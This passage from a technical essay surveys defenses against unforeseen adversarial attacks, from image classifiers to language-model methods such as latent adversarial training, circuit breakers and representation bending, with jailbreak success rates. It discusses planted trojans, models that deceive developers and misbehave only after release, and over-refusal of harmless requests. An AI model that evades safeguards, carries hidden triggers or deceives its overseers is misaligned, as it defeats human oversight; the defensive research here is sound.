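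*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) points out that the LPIPS attack is stronger than all the attacks in the test and already includes a large part of them. Laidlaw and colleagues' own measurements support this, since nearly every image that was vulnerable to $L_2$ changes or warping was also vulnerable to the LPIPS attack. PAT was not trained on the five attacks specifically, but most of the images they produce lay within the set it searched. It is still an achievement that nobody had to list the attacks. But the result is evidence that training against a broader set of image changes works, and gives little evidence of protection against attacks outside that set. Protection was weak even within the set, where the strongest LPIPS attack reduced the most robust classifier in the study to 2.4% accuracy.

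The other challenge concerns the features themselves. Azizmalayeri and Rohban (2021), in *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training*, noticed that PAT differs from standard training in a second way. Its training attack has no fixed limit on every change, and instead subtracts a penalty for large changes from the loss it is trying to raise. They kept the penalty but replaced LPIPS with the plain $L_2$ norm:

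$$\max_\delta\; \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta), y\big) - \lambda \lVert \delta \rVert_2$$

The paper's method averaged 5.9% higher accuracy against unseen attacks than the best comparable methods on CIFAR-10, and 3.2% higher on ImageNet-100, when the methods were tuned to similar accuracy on clean images. The paper attributes this to a penalty that adapts to each picture, so that pictures the model classifies confidently are changed a lot and those it already misclassifies are hardly changed. It also suggests that LPIPS may steer attacks toward the background, because a network's features respond mainly to the object in the picture.

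If they are right, much of PAT's success had little to do with the network's features. Either way, PAT uses those features only to decide which pictures to search. It still changes pixels and computes its loss on the final label, unlike methods that apply their loss to the activations.

### A bound on the gap

Dai and colleagues did put the features into the loss, and they derived the idea from a bound. Split a classifier into a part $h$ that computes features from the picture and a part $g$ that turns the features into scores for the classes. Let $S(x)$ be the set of attacked versions of $x$ that the training searches, and $U(x)$ a larger set that the attacker actually uses. The variation of the features over a set $N$ is

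$$V(h, N) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\max_{x_1, x_2 \in N(x)} \lVert h(x_1) - h(x_2) \rVert_2\right]$$

This is the greatest distance that an attacker restricted to $N$ can put between the features of two versions of the same picture, averaged over pictures. Let $L_S$ and $L_U$ be the average losses under the worst attack in each set. Then

$$L_U - L_S \;\le\; \rho\,\sigma\, V(h, U)$$

where $\sigma$ limits how fast the scores can change as the features change, and $\rho$ limits how fast the loss can change as the scores change. In words, an unseen attack can do much more damage than the training attack only if it moves the features a long way.

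The worst picture in $U(x)$ and the worst one in $S(x)$ both lie in $U(x)$, so their features differ by no more than the maximum in the definition of variation. The scores then differ by at most $\sigma$ times that amount, and the losses by at most $\rho$ times the difference in scores. Averaging over pictures gives the bound. If $\rho\sigma = 1$ and the variation is 0.3, a training loss of 0.5 guarantees a loss of at most 0.8 under the unseen attack.

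A developer who doesn't know $U$ can measure only $V(h, S)$, and reducing it helps only if it is connected to $V(h, U)$. Dai and colleagues describe this connection with an expansion function $s$, which satisfies $V(h, U) \le s(V(h, S))$ for every feature extractor the model could learn and shrinks to zero as its argument does. Sometimes no such function exists. For example, if $S$ contains only the original picture, $V(h, S)$ is zero for every network, however large $V(h, U)$ is. For linear features and attacks limited by norms like those above, they prove that a linear expansion function exists, as long as the features don't respond far more strongly in some directions than in others. For real networks they have only measurements. Across 315 saved models, a linear function of $V(h, S)$ with a fairly small slope bounded the variation under larger or additional $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ changes.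 They acknowledge that the bound itself can be loose.

The resulting method, variation regularization, adds $\lambda$ times the variation over $S$ to the adversarial training loss. For ResNet-18, a fairly small network, the accuracies without and with the extra term were:

| Images and training attack | Clean images | Training attack | Worst of all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $L_2$ | 88.5% → 85.2% | 66.7% → 67.4% | 0.3% → 11.8% |
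| CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ | 82.8% → 72.9% | 47.5% → 48.8% | 2.5% → 12.6% |
| CIFAR-100, $L_\infty$ | 54.9% → 49.0% | 22.7% → 25.0% | 2.4% → 3.5% |
| ImageNette, $L_2$ | 88.9% → 85.2% | 85.0% → 83.1% | 0.0% → 6.8% |
| ImageNette, $L_\infty$ | 80.6% → 78.0% | 49.6% → 50.8% | 25.7% → 31.8% |

The last column covers the training attack, larger $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ changes, warping and recoloring. Accuracy rose in every row but remained low. Much of the gain came from warping, where accuracy for the first model rose from 0.8% to 34.4%. The gain for the $L_\infty$ model on CIFAR-10 came with a ten-point drop in accuracy on clean images. Adding the term to PAT barely reduced accuracy on clean images. In one setting, it raised accuracy under the strongest LPIPS attack from 9.8% to 30.8%, but raised accuracy against the worst of four standard attacks by only one point, to 28.8%.

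Of the image results, these are the most relevant to the case for shaping representations, because constraining what the network computes improved its resistance to attacks not seen in training. They are less relevant than the word "features" suggests, though, because $h$ is the entire network in the main experiments, so the penalty applies to the final scores and not directly to the hidden layers.

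### Defenses that mostly blocked the test

Adversarial logit pairing, an earlier defense from 2018, also worked on the final scores, called logits. It trains a classifier to give a picture and its attacked version similar logits. Maini and colleagues list logit pairing among the defenses whose claims did not hold up against more thorough attacks. The title of one re-evaluation they cite, by Mosbach and colleagues in 2018, summarizes the problem: *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*. Plain adversarial training held up under scrutiny over the same years.

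Most attacks in these experiments use gradients to decide how to change the picture, so a defense can get good results by making the gradients useless while leaving the harmful inputs in place. Researchers call this gradient masking, and Tramèr and Boneh traced one case of it to particular parts of a network. Most pixels in a picture of a handwritten digit are zero, and a model trained on $L_\infty$ changes of up to 0.3 learned first-layer filters that ignore pixel values below roughly that threshold. Small changes then have no effect, which is real protection against $L_\infty$ attacks. An $L_1$ or $L_2$ attacker can change the output by pushing a few pixels past the threshold, but the gradient below it is zero, so a gradient search can't detect that a larger change would work.

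The choice of test attack can greatly change measured robustness. When Maini and colleagues tested a digit classifier trained on $L_\infty$ attacks, it kept 61.8% accuracy under a gradient-based $L_1$ attack and 5.3% under a gradient-free one. On CIFAR-10, a model trained on a gradient-based $L_1$ attack kept 69.1% accuracy under that attack and 8.4% under the gradient-free one. Using more attacks and restarting each search up to ten times also lowered the score of the digit classifier trained on their switching attack, from 65.2% under a test like Tramèr and Boneh's to 58.4%.

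Dai and colleagues tested variation regularization more rigorously than logit pairing was first tested. For $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ perturbations, they used AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, one of which doesn't use gradients. But the largest gains were against warping, which AutoAttack doesn't cover.

Evaluators of language models could make the same mistake. GCG and optimized embeddings both follow gradients, so a defense that flattens the model's response to small changes could defeat them without making harmful answers harder to reach by other methods. Human testers and PAIR don't need gradients, so their failure is better evidence of robustness, as is the failure of attackers who adapt to the defense.

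### From a wrong label to a harmful answer

The image results above date from 2019 to 2022 and come from networks that are small by the standards of 2026. Their percentages are a poor guide to how today's largest vision models would perform, but language models fail in similar ways. More training on one attack can weaken protection against others. Protection extends furthest to attacks that resemble those in training, as it did from PAT's search to warping and from MixAT's paraphrases to PAIR. Robust image models also lose accuracy on clean pictures, much as robust language models refuse harmless requests more often.

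The attempts to generalize to unseen attacks carry over less well to language models. They all rely on image attacks leaving the right answer unchanged. Because of this, Laidlaw and colleagues could hope to enclose the attacks in a set around each picture, and Dai and colleagues could ask for features that stay nearly constant over such a set. Jailbreaks have no such limit. A developer who wants similar stability in a language model has to decide which inputs should produce the same internal state, and "all requests for harmful help" is much harder to define than "all pictures that look like this one."

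Attackers also need different things from the two kinds of model, which may give a language model's defender an advantage. An attack on an image classifier succeeds if it produces one wrong label. With 100 classes, 99 labels are wrong. Kang and colleagues made their attackers aim for a particular wrong label, but a single output was still enough. Someone who wants detailed harmful instructions from a language model needs hundreds of tokens in a row that stay on topic and are accurate enough to use, and the defense can act at any of those tokens.

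Suppose a defense has an independent 1% chance of stopping a harmful answer at each token. A 300-token answer is then completed with probability $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. A defense that weak would barely help an image classifier, which gives its answer only once.

The advantage is probably smaller in practice, because an attack that hides harmful content from the defense at one token will often hide it at the next. The attacker can also try again. If each try has a 5% chance of success, about 60 tries give a 95% chance of at least one complete answer. False alarms accumulate too. If the defense wrongly interrupts harmless text at one token in a thousand, it will spoil about a quarter of harmless 300-token answers. Some harmful answers are also short. For example, the bookshop's assistant could give away the ending of a novel in four words.

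## Why might changing internal processes stop attacks nobody listed?

Nobody can list every way to ask for something harmful. But however an attacker words the request, the attack succeeds only if the model writes the harmful answer, which it has to compute from its activations. If the model always does so through much the same internal process, a developer could disable that process instead of trying to list every attack. This is the central argument for representation-level training. It comes partly from an older worry that an AI system could behave well throughout training and then do something terrible in a situation nobody had tested.

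### Describing an input instead of finding it

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed training an adversary to find inputs on which a model behaves unacceptably, and then penalizing the model for that behavior. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) develops the proposal and gives Christiano's example of why searching over inputs may not be enough. RSA-2048 is a very large number whose two prime factors nobody knows. Suppose a model misbehaves only when its input contains those primes. The model can check them with one multiplication, but the adversary would have to factor the number to trigger the misbehavior. Training would never reveal the problem, and someone might publish the factors after the model's release.

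Christiano proposed relaxing the adversary's task so that it only has to describe an input, not produce it. One such description is "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048." Hubinger calls these descriptions pseudo-inputs. Christiano required that it still be fairly easy for a model to behave acceptably under all of them, and that it be easy for the adversary to find one that exposes bad behavior if any exists. "Any input that would make the model want to kill everyone" is not allowed, because it assumes the failure that the adversary is supposed to demonstrate.

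Hubinger preferred to weight descriptions by how likely they are. If $C$ stands for unacceptable behavior after release and $\alpha$ for a description that fits the input, then

$$P(C) \;\ge\; P(\alpha)\cdot P(C \mid \alpha)$$

and he approximates $P(C)$ by the largest value that any description gives to the right-hand side. If a description fits 1% of the inputs after release and the model misbehaves on half of those, the overall probability of misbehavior is at least 0.5%.

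However, nobody can run a model on a description, so someone has to look inside the model to judge what it would do. Hubinger concluded that the proposal had little chance of working without a way to make models transparent enough for that. He was mainly concerned with models that deceive their developers and didn't discuss jailbreaks. Later researchers kept the idea of giving the adversary in training an easier task than a real attacker faces.

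### Changing the activations directly

*Latent Adversarial Training* (Jermyn, 2022) describes a form of adversarial training that developers could run. An adversary called the Surgeon changes the model's activations during training, and the developer trains the model to behave well despite those changes. Suppose a model would misbehave only if it saw the factors of RSA-2048, a number too large to factor in practice. The Surgeon could trigger the misbehavior by finding the change in activations that the factors would cause, without having to factor the number.

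The Surgeon needs limits, because an adversary that can rewrite the last layer can make any model output any word. Jermyn suggested barring it from the last few layers, letting it change perhaps a tenth of the activations in a layer, and capping the size of each change. A reader replied that the cap could keep the Surgeon from triggering the bad behavior. If the switch is a single activation that jumps from very small to very large, a capped change can't flip it, and causing the jump through many small changes earlier in the network might be as hard as factoring the number. Another reader worried that training would push the model to scramble its internal computations until the Surgeon couldn't find the switch, which would leave the bad behavior in place.

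*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze et al., 2024) gave the rationale that most later work on latent adversarial training (LAT) repeats. The space of possible inputs is vast, but as a network processes an input, it gradually compresses it into the more abstract concepts it uses to make its prediction. A failure that is hard to trigger through the input may therefore be easier to trigger by disturbing those concepts. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) gives the same rationale.

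The adversary in LAT can also put the network into states that no real input could produce. Casper and colleagues don't expect attackers to have access to the activations, but they give the adversary this power in the hope of covering failures they can't foresee. In a talk, *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing*, Casper compares testing models under such attacks to designing a building to carry five times the greatest load it should ever face.

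Let $f(x)$ be the activations that an input $x$ produces at the layer under attack. LAT searches the states within a distance $\epsilon$ of $f(x)$, so it covers an attack that turns $x$ into $x'$ if

$$\lVert f(x') - f(x) \rVert \le \epsilon$$

no matter how strange $x'$ looks as text. This is the old objective for image classifiers with the allowed set moved inside the network, and attacks outside the set may still work. With pixels, a developer can at least look at a change of size $\epsilon$ and judge how large it is. Casper and colleagues found the size of a latent perturbation difficult to interpret or to choose in a principled way, so a developer can't easily tell in advance which jailbreaks the set contains.

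Their experiments support the rationale more strongly for photographs than for text. They tested photo classifiers against 18 kinds of attack absent from training. LAT improved a combined measure of accuracy with and without attacks 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did. For a text classifier facing attacks written by people, LAT's advantage over training on perturbed embeddings was only 1.1%.

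They also ran a test similar to the RSA-2048 example. They planted trojans, which are hidden responses to secret triggers, in Llama-2-7B-Chat and then trained the model without using the triggers. LAT removed the trojans better than embedding perturbations did with one dataset and worse with another, and some configurations of either method made the trojans harder to remove. Their best results in transformers came from fairly early layers, such as layer 4 of 32. This fits somewhat poorly with an explanation based on concepts becoming more abstract with depth. They did not test jailbreaks.

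### From a stronger adversary to a shared process

Circuit breakers are meant to remove a model's ability to produce harmful output. Zou and colleagues contrast them with input filters, which reduce a model's exposure to attacks, and adversarial training, which removes particular vulnerabilities. They call their approach "attack-agnostic" because, they argue, the representation behind a harmful output "is independent of any attack capable of eliciting it."

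In the bookshop, the customer with the publisher story, the supposed proofreader and the customer who controls the first words of the reply all need the assistant to recall who the murderer is and say it. If training disrupts the assistant's activations whenever it starts to do that, all three should fail at the same point, and so should a customer with a trick nobody has thought of.

Research on fine-tuning gives some reason to expect a common process. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo et al., 2024) cites evidence that fine-tuning does little to change what a model knows and can do. One group of researchers likened fine-tuning to a wrapper around a stable set of capabilities. If they are right, the process that produces harmful answers largely survives refusal training, which would explain why jailbreaks work and would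 give developers something stable to target. But representation-level training is also a form of fine-tuning, so it might only add another wrapper.

### The argument in four premises

At its strongest, the argument runs as follows:

1. The developer can specify the outputs to block.
2. A stable set of internal states, $R$, accompanies those outputs, and training can disable $R$, so that a model in one of these states no longer goes on to produce a blocked output.
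3. Every attack that succeeds against the original model brings it into $R$.
4. Once training has disabled $R$, no other internal states yield the blocked outputs.

Therefore, no attack can obtain a blocked output from the trained model. Suppose one did. If it relied on a process that already worked in the original model, it would pass through $R$ (premise 3), where training has disabled that process (premise 2). If it relied on any other process, it would contradict premise 4. The proof doesn't depend on what the attack looks like, so it covers attacks nobody has invented yet.

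All four premises are empirical, and each could be only partly true. If the specification in premise 1 is incomplete, the model isn't protected against requests for whatever the developer left out. Zou and colleagues limit their claim to content that a model should never produce, but a lot of text is harmful only in some settings. For example, the bookshop's manager may want the assistant to summarize endings for an internal catalog.

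Premise 2 can fail in two ways. If harmless text also uses some of the states in $R$, disabling them makes the model less useful. If each kind of harm has its own states, disabling the ones used for text about fraud may have no effect on harmful text about weapons.

When premise 3 or 4 holds only in part, some attacks still work, and how much that matters depends on the attacker. Suppose 19 out of 20 equally effective types of attack lead into $R$. Training then stops all 19, including any the developer never heard of, and the average success rate falls by 95%. But an attacker who tries all 20 types still gets the answer. The argument is therefore much stronger for resistance to unseen attacks than for resistance to adaptive ones.

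### A model with two numbers

A toy example shows how premises 3 and 4 can fail. Suppose a model's entire internal state consists of two numbers, $a$ and $b$, which determine a harm score:

$$s = 2a + 2b$$

The model gives a harmful answer whenever $s$ is above 1. The developer collects some harmful answers, notices that $a$ is high in all of them, and builds a defense that always sets $a$ to zero.

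| State $(a, b)$ | Score before | Score after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.1) | 1.8 | 0.2 | blocked |
| (0.1, 0.9) | 2.0 | 1.8 | still harmful |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 2.8 | 1.2 | still harmful |

If all the answers the developer collected resemble the top row, the defense will succeed in every test on similar answers. An attack that produces the state (0.1, 0.9) gets through because it hardly depended on $a$, so premise 3 is false. The bottom row shows an attacker who relied on $a$ before the defense and responded by raising $b$ from 0.1 to 0.6. Any $b$ above 0.5 is now enough without $a$, so premise 4 is also false.

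The defense also affects harmless requests. A request with the state (0.4, 0) has a score of 0.8 and was never dangerous, but the model still loses whatever useful information $a$ carried.

Setting both numbers to zero would block every harmful answer, but it would degrade harmless answers more than setting only one to zero. To know that $b$ matters, the developer also needs at least one harmful answer in which $b$ is high. Real models compute thousands of numbers for each token at each layer, and harmfulness may not be a simple sum of a few of them. But the example shows that a defense can remove a real cause of harmful output and still leave the model able to produce it.

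### A chance to interrupt at every token

Zou and colleagues add that an attacker has to keep control of the model through every step of a long answer. This makes premise 3 easier to satisfy, because the model only has to enter $R$ at some point before the attacker has the information, not necessarily while reading the request.

The difference matters most for disguised requests. A model may process such a request much as it would a harmless one, but once it starts to answer, the harmful text it has written may bring it into $R$. In one of Zou and colleagues' examples, the circuit breakers took effect only after the model had begun to write.

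More steps don't help if an attack can keep the model outside $R$ for the whole answer, for example by holding the toy model at (0.1, 0.9).

### Covering outputs instead of attacks

Zou and colleagues write that developers do not need to identify every input that could trigger harmful output, and need only "coverage of a well defined set" of outputs. For models that already refuse harmful requests, the researchers found it practical to delete the request from the training examples and keep only the harmful answer, so these examples contain no attack.

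Attackers can always invent new attacks, but the developer has the advantage of deciding what the model must not produce. A single harmful answer can also stand in for many attacks, since people who want the same instructions are looking for roughly the same content.

However, harmful outputs are also far too numerous to list. The same instructions can appear in another language, in a cipher or as dialogue in a story. Developers therefore train on a sample, and the protection depends on how well the sample represents the rest. To build their sample, Sheshadri and colleagues used one language model, Mistral-7B, to write harmful requests. They grouped these by similarity, kept one from each group, and used another model, Zephyr-7B-Beta, to write the harmful answers. The grouping makes the sample more varied, but it can't add kinds of harm that were missing from Mistral-7B's requests.

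Zou and colleagues tested whether training on one category of harm protects against others. Training on a broad category, harmful and illegal activities, gave better protection in the other categories than training on a narrow one such as cybercrime. They also suggest that developers could reduce dishonesty or power-seeking by changing the training examples. Premise 1 is harder to satisfy for dishonesty, because a false sentence is dishonest only if the model has reason to know better, and the text alone doesn't show whether it does.

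Some methods need no harmful outputs. In Casper and colleagues' version of LAT, the adversary looks for any perturbation that makes the model do badly on examples of good behavior. Sheshadri and colleagues compared this with a version in which the adversary pushes the model toward particular harmful answers. The two versions protected the model about equally well against some jailbreaks, but the one without harmful answers did much worse against others. These results suggest that choosing examples of harm improves protection, though it is extra work for the developer.

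The bookshop's developer needs examples of an assistant giving away endings, but no longer has to imagine every story a customer might tell to get a spoiler. Examples from a few dozen novels may be enough to protect every novel in the shop if the model represents all spoilers in much the same way. If it represents each ending separately, the developer will have to add examples whenever the shop gets a new novel.

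## How do the training methods change internal representations?

Circuit breakers train the model so that its activations on harmful text move away from the original model's activations on that text. LAT trains the model to answer well while an adversary disturbs its activations, without specifying where they should move. Both methods need the four premises of the previous section to hold at least roughly, but they rely most on different ones.

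### Two sets of text and some small matrices

Representation rerouting (RR), the main circuit-breaker method, starts with two sets of text. One of them, the circuit-breaker set, contains harmful text whose activations the training should disrupt. To build it, Zou and colleagues had a language model without safety restrictions write short harmful requests and answers in many categories, then discarded examples whose wording overlapped too much with HarmBench's requests. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they deleted the requests, which keeps the model's tendency to refuse from affecting these activations.

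The retain set contains text whose activations should stay the same. It includes ordinary conversations from the UltraChat dataset, harmless requests from XSTest that sound alarming and, for Llama-3, examples of refusals. Since XSTest is in the training data, it's a poor test of whether RR makes a model refuse too much. In *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested the circuit-breaker version of Llama-3 that Zou and colleagues released. This model answered 85.8% of XSTest's requests, about the same as the original model's 85.1%. On a different set of harmless requests, it answered 52.4%, compared with 92.0% for the original.

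RR keeps the original weights fixed and trains low-rank adapters, each of which adds the product of two narrow matrices, $BA$, to a weight matrix $W$. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns and the adapter has rank 16, $W$ holds about 16.8 million numbers and the adapter about 131,000. Zou and colleagues found that training adapters was more stable and preserved harmless behavior better than changing the weights directly. They put adapters in layers 0 to 20 and applied the losses at layers 10 and 20. Training ran for 150 steps, which took 20 minutes on one A100 graphics processor.

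### The rerouting and retain losses

Let $h_0$ be the original model's activation for a token and $h$ the activation of the model in training. For text in the circuit-breaker set, the rerouting loss is

$$L_{\text{RR}} = \text{ReLU}\left(\frac{h_0\cdot h}{\lVert h_0\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert}\right)$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. For text in the retain set, the loss is the distance between the vectors:

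$$L_{\text{retain}} = \lVert h_0 - h\rVert_2$$

Suppose the original activation is $(3, 4)$. Before training, the new model's activation is the same, so the rerouting loss is 1. If training moves it to $(4, -3)$, the loss is zero, because $3\cdot 4 + 4\cdot(-3) = 0$. Other positions give these values:

| New activation | Cosine | Rerouting loss, if the text is harmful | Retain loss, if it is harmless |
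|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (6, 8) | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| (5, 0) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 4.5 |
| (4, −3) | 0 | 0 | 7.1 |
| (−3, −4) | −1 | 0 | 10 |

Making the vector longer doesn't lower the rerouting loss, and neither does turning it beyond a right angle.

The weights on the two losses change during training. At step $t$ of $T$, the total is

$$L = \alpha\left(1-\frac{t}{2T}\right)L_{\text{RR}} + \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,L_{\text{retain}}$$

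With $\alpha = 10$, the value used for Llama-3, the rerouting loss starts with a weight of almost 10 and the retain loss with a weight of almost 0. Halfway through training, the weights are 7.5 and 2.5, and at the end both are 5. Training therefore disrupts the model's states on harmful text first, then repairs the damage to its states on harmless text.

In a space with thousands of dimensions, many directions are at right angles to $h_0$, and the loss is the same for all of them, so it doesn't specifically push the model toward a refusal. The layers above 20 keep their old weights and receive activations unlike those they were trained on, which is probably why the model often breaks off into gibberish. Even when the new activations are at right angles to $h_0$, the network could in principle still carry the harmful information in a new direction.

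### Which parts of rerouting matter

Zou and colleagues removed or replaced parts of representation rerouting (RR) and measured the average attack success rate over six attacks. For Llama-3, the rate was 2.5% with the full method and 5.8% without the examples meant to bypass refusal. Removing refusals from the retain set lowered the rate to 0.6% but made the model less capable.

They also tried sending harmful activations toward random vectors. RMU, an earlier method for removing dangerous knowledge, uses one fixed random direction, and its loss failed to converge on Llama-3. Drawing a new vector with positive entries at each step worked, but left an attack success rate (ASR) of 9.7%. On Mistral-7B, RMU's loss did converge, and its ASR was 2.8%, compared with 7.0% for RR. However, the RMU model scored 7.1 on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation quality, while the RR model scored 7.5.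 The cosine loss is therefore useful because it trains reliably and preserves the model's abilities, although it doesn't always block the most attacks.

Zou and colleagues did not use any attacks in the training losses, but they did use stored attack prompts from HarmBench's validation set to choose settings such as the learning schedule. Developers who want to defend against unknown attacks would have to choose these settings without examples of those attacks.

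"Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers" tested whether RR changed the activations as intended by giving Llama-3 the opening of a harmful reply and comparing its activations with and without circuit breakers. The cosine similarity between the two sets of activations began to fall sharply from layer 10 while the model was still processing the opening, with little change at layer 5. The losses at layers 10 and 20 should produce this pattern, so the result confirms that the effect of training carries over to new harmful text.

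The activations often also became much longer, although neither loss rewards length. In one test on Mistral that disguised a key word, the cosines fell only slightly after the model began to write, while the activations in later layers became much longer. The model's behavior may therefore depend on more than the change in angle that the loss was designed to cause. Zou and colleagues examined only three openings, which is too few to show how often this happens.

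RR relies most on premises 2 and 3. The harmful text used in training has to put the model into the relevant states, and attacks have to put it into the same states. A harmful state that no training text produces can change only as a side effect.

### Choosing a destination for harmful states

Representation bending, the method of Yousefpour and colleagues, adds a destination. Let $h_s$ and $h_u$ be activations on safe and unsafe text, with a superscript 0 for the original model. The loss is

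$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert h_s-h_s^0\rVert - \alpha\lVert h_u-h_u^0\rVert - \beta\,\text{sim}(A_u) + \gamma\,\text{KL}$$

The first term keeps activations on saft text close to their original values, and the second pushes activations on unsafe text away from theirs. $A_u$ is a set of activations on harmful requests, some followed by harmful answers and others by refusals, and $\text{sim}$ is the average cosine similarity between pairs of them. Since the first term keeps the activations for refusals in place, the third should draw those for harmful answers toward a common, refusal-like direction. KL measures how far the output probabilities on safe text have moved from the original model's.

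A representation can move without changing direction. In the table above, moving from $(3,4)$ to $(6,8)$ leaves RR's rerouting loss at 1 but would lower this loss, because the new vector is 5 units away. The second term also has no floor, while RR's loss stops at zero. Yousefpour and colleagues acknowledge that the results were sometimes sensitive to the coefficients, and the lack of a floor may be one reason. They got the best results by applying the loss at layers 20 and later.

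The table compares the method with RMU, circuit breakers and negative preference optimization (NPO), which lowers the probability of harmful answers without using a training loss on activations. The columns show the average attack success rate (ASR) over five sets of text prompts and over three stronger attacks: GCG, prefilling and optimized embeddings.

| Training | Mistral, text prompts | Mistral, stronger attacks | Llama-3, text prompts | Llama-3, stronger attacks |
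|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 1.2% | 13.6% | 1.1% | 26.5% |
| RMU | 11.9% | 23.3% | 7.9% | 15.6% |
| Circuit breakers, retrained | 13.9% | 28.1% | 2.9% | 18.0% |
| Circuit breakers, as released | 11.4% | 12.2% | 6.6% | 10.2% |
| Representation bending | 3.5% | 2.8% | 3.0% | 3.3% |

Yousefpour and colleagues attribute NPO's weakness against the stronger attacks to its lack of control over the model's internals. The Llama-3 results fit this explanation, but the Mistral results don't, because RMU and the retrained circuit breakers did worse than NPO even though they act on activations. The two circuit-breaker models for Mistral also differ by 16 points under the stronger attacks, so details of training evidently matter as much as whether a method acts on outputs or activations.

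Not all of these tests count as unseen attacks. One of the five sets of text prompts consists of ready-made jailbreaks from the same source as the training data, which suggests that the training included jailbreaks too. The protection against GCG, prefilling and embedding attacks is better evidence of generalization.

Yousefpour and colleagues found that training increased the distance between activations on harmful and harmless prompts, especially in later layers. Because the loss directly rewards moving harmful activations, this mainly shows that the optimization worked. When they forced the trained model to begin its answer with a harmful opening, it then produced random tokens with low confidence. But fine-tuning on unsafe data brought the harmful answers back, so the model could still relearn them.

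Like RR, representation bending works only if its training text produces the right internal states. It requires a stronger version of premise 2 than RR does, because activations from very different harmful requests have to end up pointing in a similar direction.

### Harmless requests with similar activations

Premise 2 also fails if harmless text also produces the harmful states. In the bookshop, a customer might ask whether a novel's ending is too sad for a child. The assistant can answer without a spoiler, but its activations may resemble those it has when it gives one. *X-Boundary* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls such requests boundary-safe and reports that existing defenses often disrupted the model's activations on them too.

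X-Boundary keeps RR's two losses and adds a third, which makes activations on refusals orthogonal to the original activations on boundary-safe answers:

$$L_{\text{sep}} = \text{ReLU}\big(\cos(h_{\text{refusal}},\, h^0_{\text{boundary}})\big)$$

The loss uses refusals because the rest of the training moves most harmful states toward refusal states. Separating refusals from boundary-safe answers should therefore also separate harmful answers from boundary-safe ones. For the boundary-safe text, Lu and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 500 harmless requests that sound alarming.

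They tested Qwen2.5-7B against three attacks that spread a harmful request over several turns of conversation, and measured how often it refused harmless requests in two test sets:

| Training, cumulative | ActorAttack | RedQueen | Crescendo | Refusals on OR-Bench | Refusals on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.0% | 39.5% | 62.0% | 1.7% | 6.0% |
| RR with single-turn harmful text | 63.0% | 11.5% | 30.0% | 6.7% | 9.2% |
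| Plus multi-turn harmful text | 15.5% | 5.5% | 12.0% | 34.0% | 20.4% |
| Plus boundary-safe answers | 15.5% | 7.0% | 16.0% | 6.3% | 18.0% |
| Plus separation loss | 17.5% | 7.5% | 16.0% | 5.3% | 10.4% |

Training on single-turn text gave considerable protection against RedQueen and Crescendo but hardly any against ActorAttack. So harmful answers alone may not be a good enough sample, even though under RR's rationale the attack is irrelevant. Adding multi-turn examples greatly improved protection against ActorAttack, but Lu and colleagues built those examples from a dataset released by ActorAttack's inventors, so this is closer to training on a known attack than to protecting against an unseen one.

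The extra harmful text also made the model refuse five times as many harmless requests on OR-Bench. The boundary-safe answers reversed this increase, but they came from the same source as OR-Bench's test requests. On XSTest, which uses requests written by people, most of the improvement came from the separation loss. The XSTest result is better evidence that reshaping the boundary helps with requests beyond the training examples.

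The same training examples can also fail on a different model. Lu and colleagues trained two small versions of DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. On the version built from Llama-8B, circuit breakers reduced ActorAttack's success rate only from 83.5% to 77.5%, while X-Boundary reduced it to 34.0%. Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models represent text differently. The training examples may also be a poor match for the long reasoning these models write.

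### Disturbing activations during training

LAT splits the network at some layer into a first part $f$, which turns text into activations, and a second part $g$, which turns activations into output. Casper and colleagues used the untargeted form:

$$\min_\theta\; \sum_i\; \max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\epsilon}\; L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

This is the usual adversarial training objective with the change $\delta_i$ added to the activations. The adversary makes the correct output $y_i$ less likely, without aiming for any particular wrong output.

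They perturbed early layers in the transformers and a late layer in the image classifier. Activations vary more along some dimensions than others, so they also tried a rescaled measure of distance, but it made no clear difference. They clipped each perturbed activation to the range found in ordinary examples to keep the adversary from reaching meaningless states.

Sheshadri and colleagues gave the adversary a goal. Each training example pairs a harmful request with a refusal $c$ and a harmful answer $r$. The adversary minimizes

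$$L_{\text{attack}} = -\log P(r\mid f(x)+\delta) - \log\big(1-P(c\mid f(x)+\delta)\big)$$

which makes the harmful answer more likely and the refusal less likely. The model then minimizes the same expression with $r$ and $c$ exchanged, while a further loss on harmless conversations preserves its usefulness.

If a model gives the harmful answer with probability 0.01, the penalty term $-\log(1-p)$ is only about 0.01. When the adversary's disturbance raises that probability to 0.6, the term rises to 0.92. The disturbance therefore makes training respond to harmful behavior that the model would almost never show on the plain request.

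Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 at once, each within its own bound, because several layers usually worked better than one. They changed only the activations of the request, because the adversary and the model train on different answers. They tried a range of values to find a suitable bound. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), which used LAT for comparison, set the bound at 6.0 in $L_2$ norm, perturbed the embeddings and layers 8, 16 and 24, and took 16 search steps per example.

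LAT also relies on premise 3, because its bound has to contain the states that attacks produce. With an original state of $(3, 4)$ and a bound of 6, training covers an attack that moves the state to $(5, 0)$, which is 4.5 away, but not one that moves it to $(4, -3)$, which is 7.1 away. Real attacks are harder to compare with the bound because they often add tokens, while LAT changes the activations of existing tokens.

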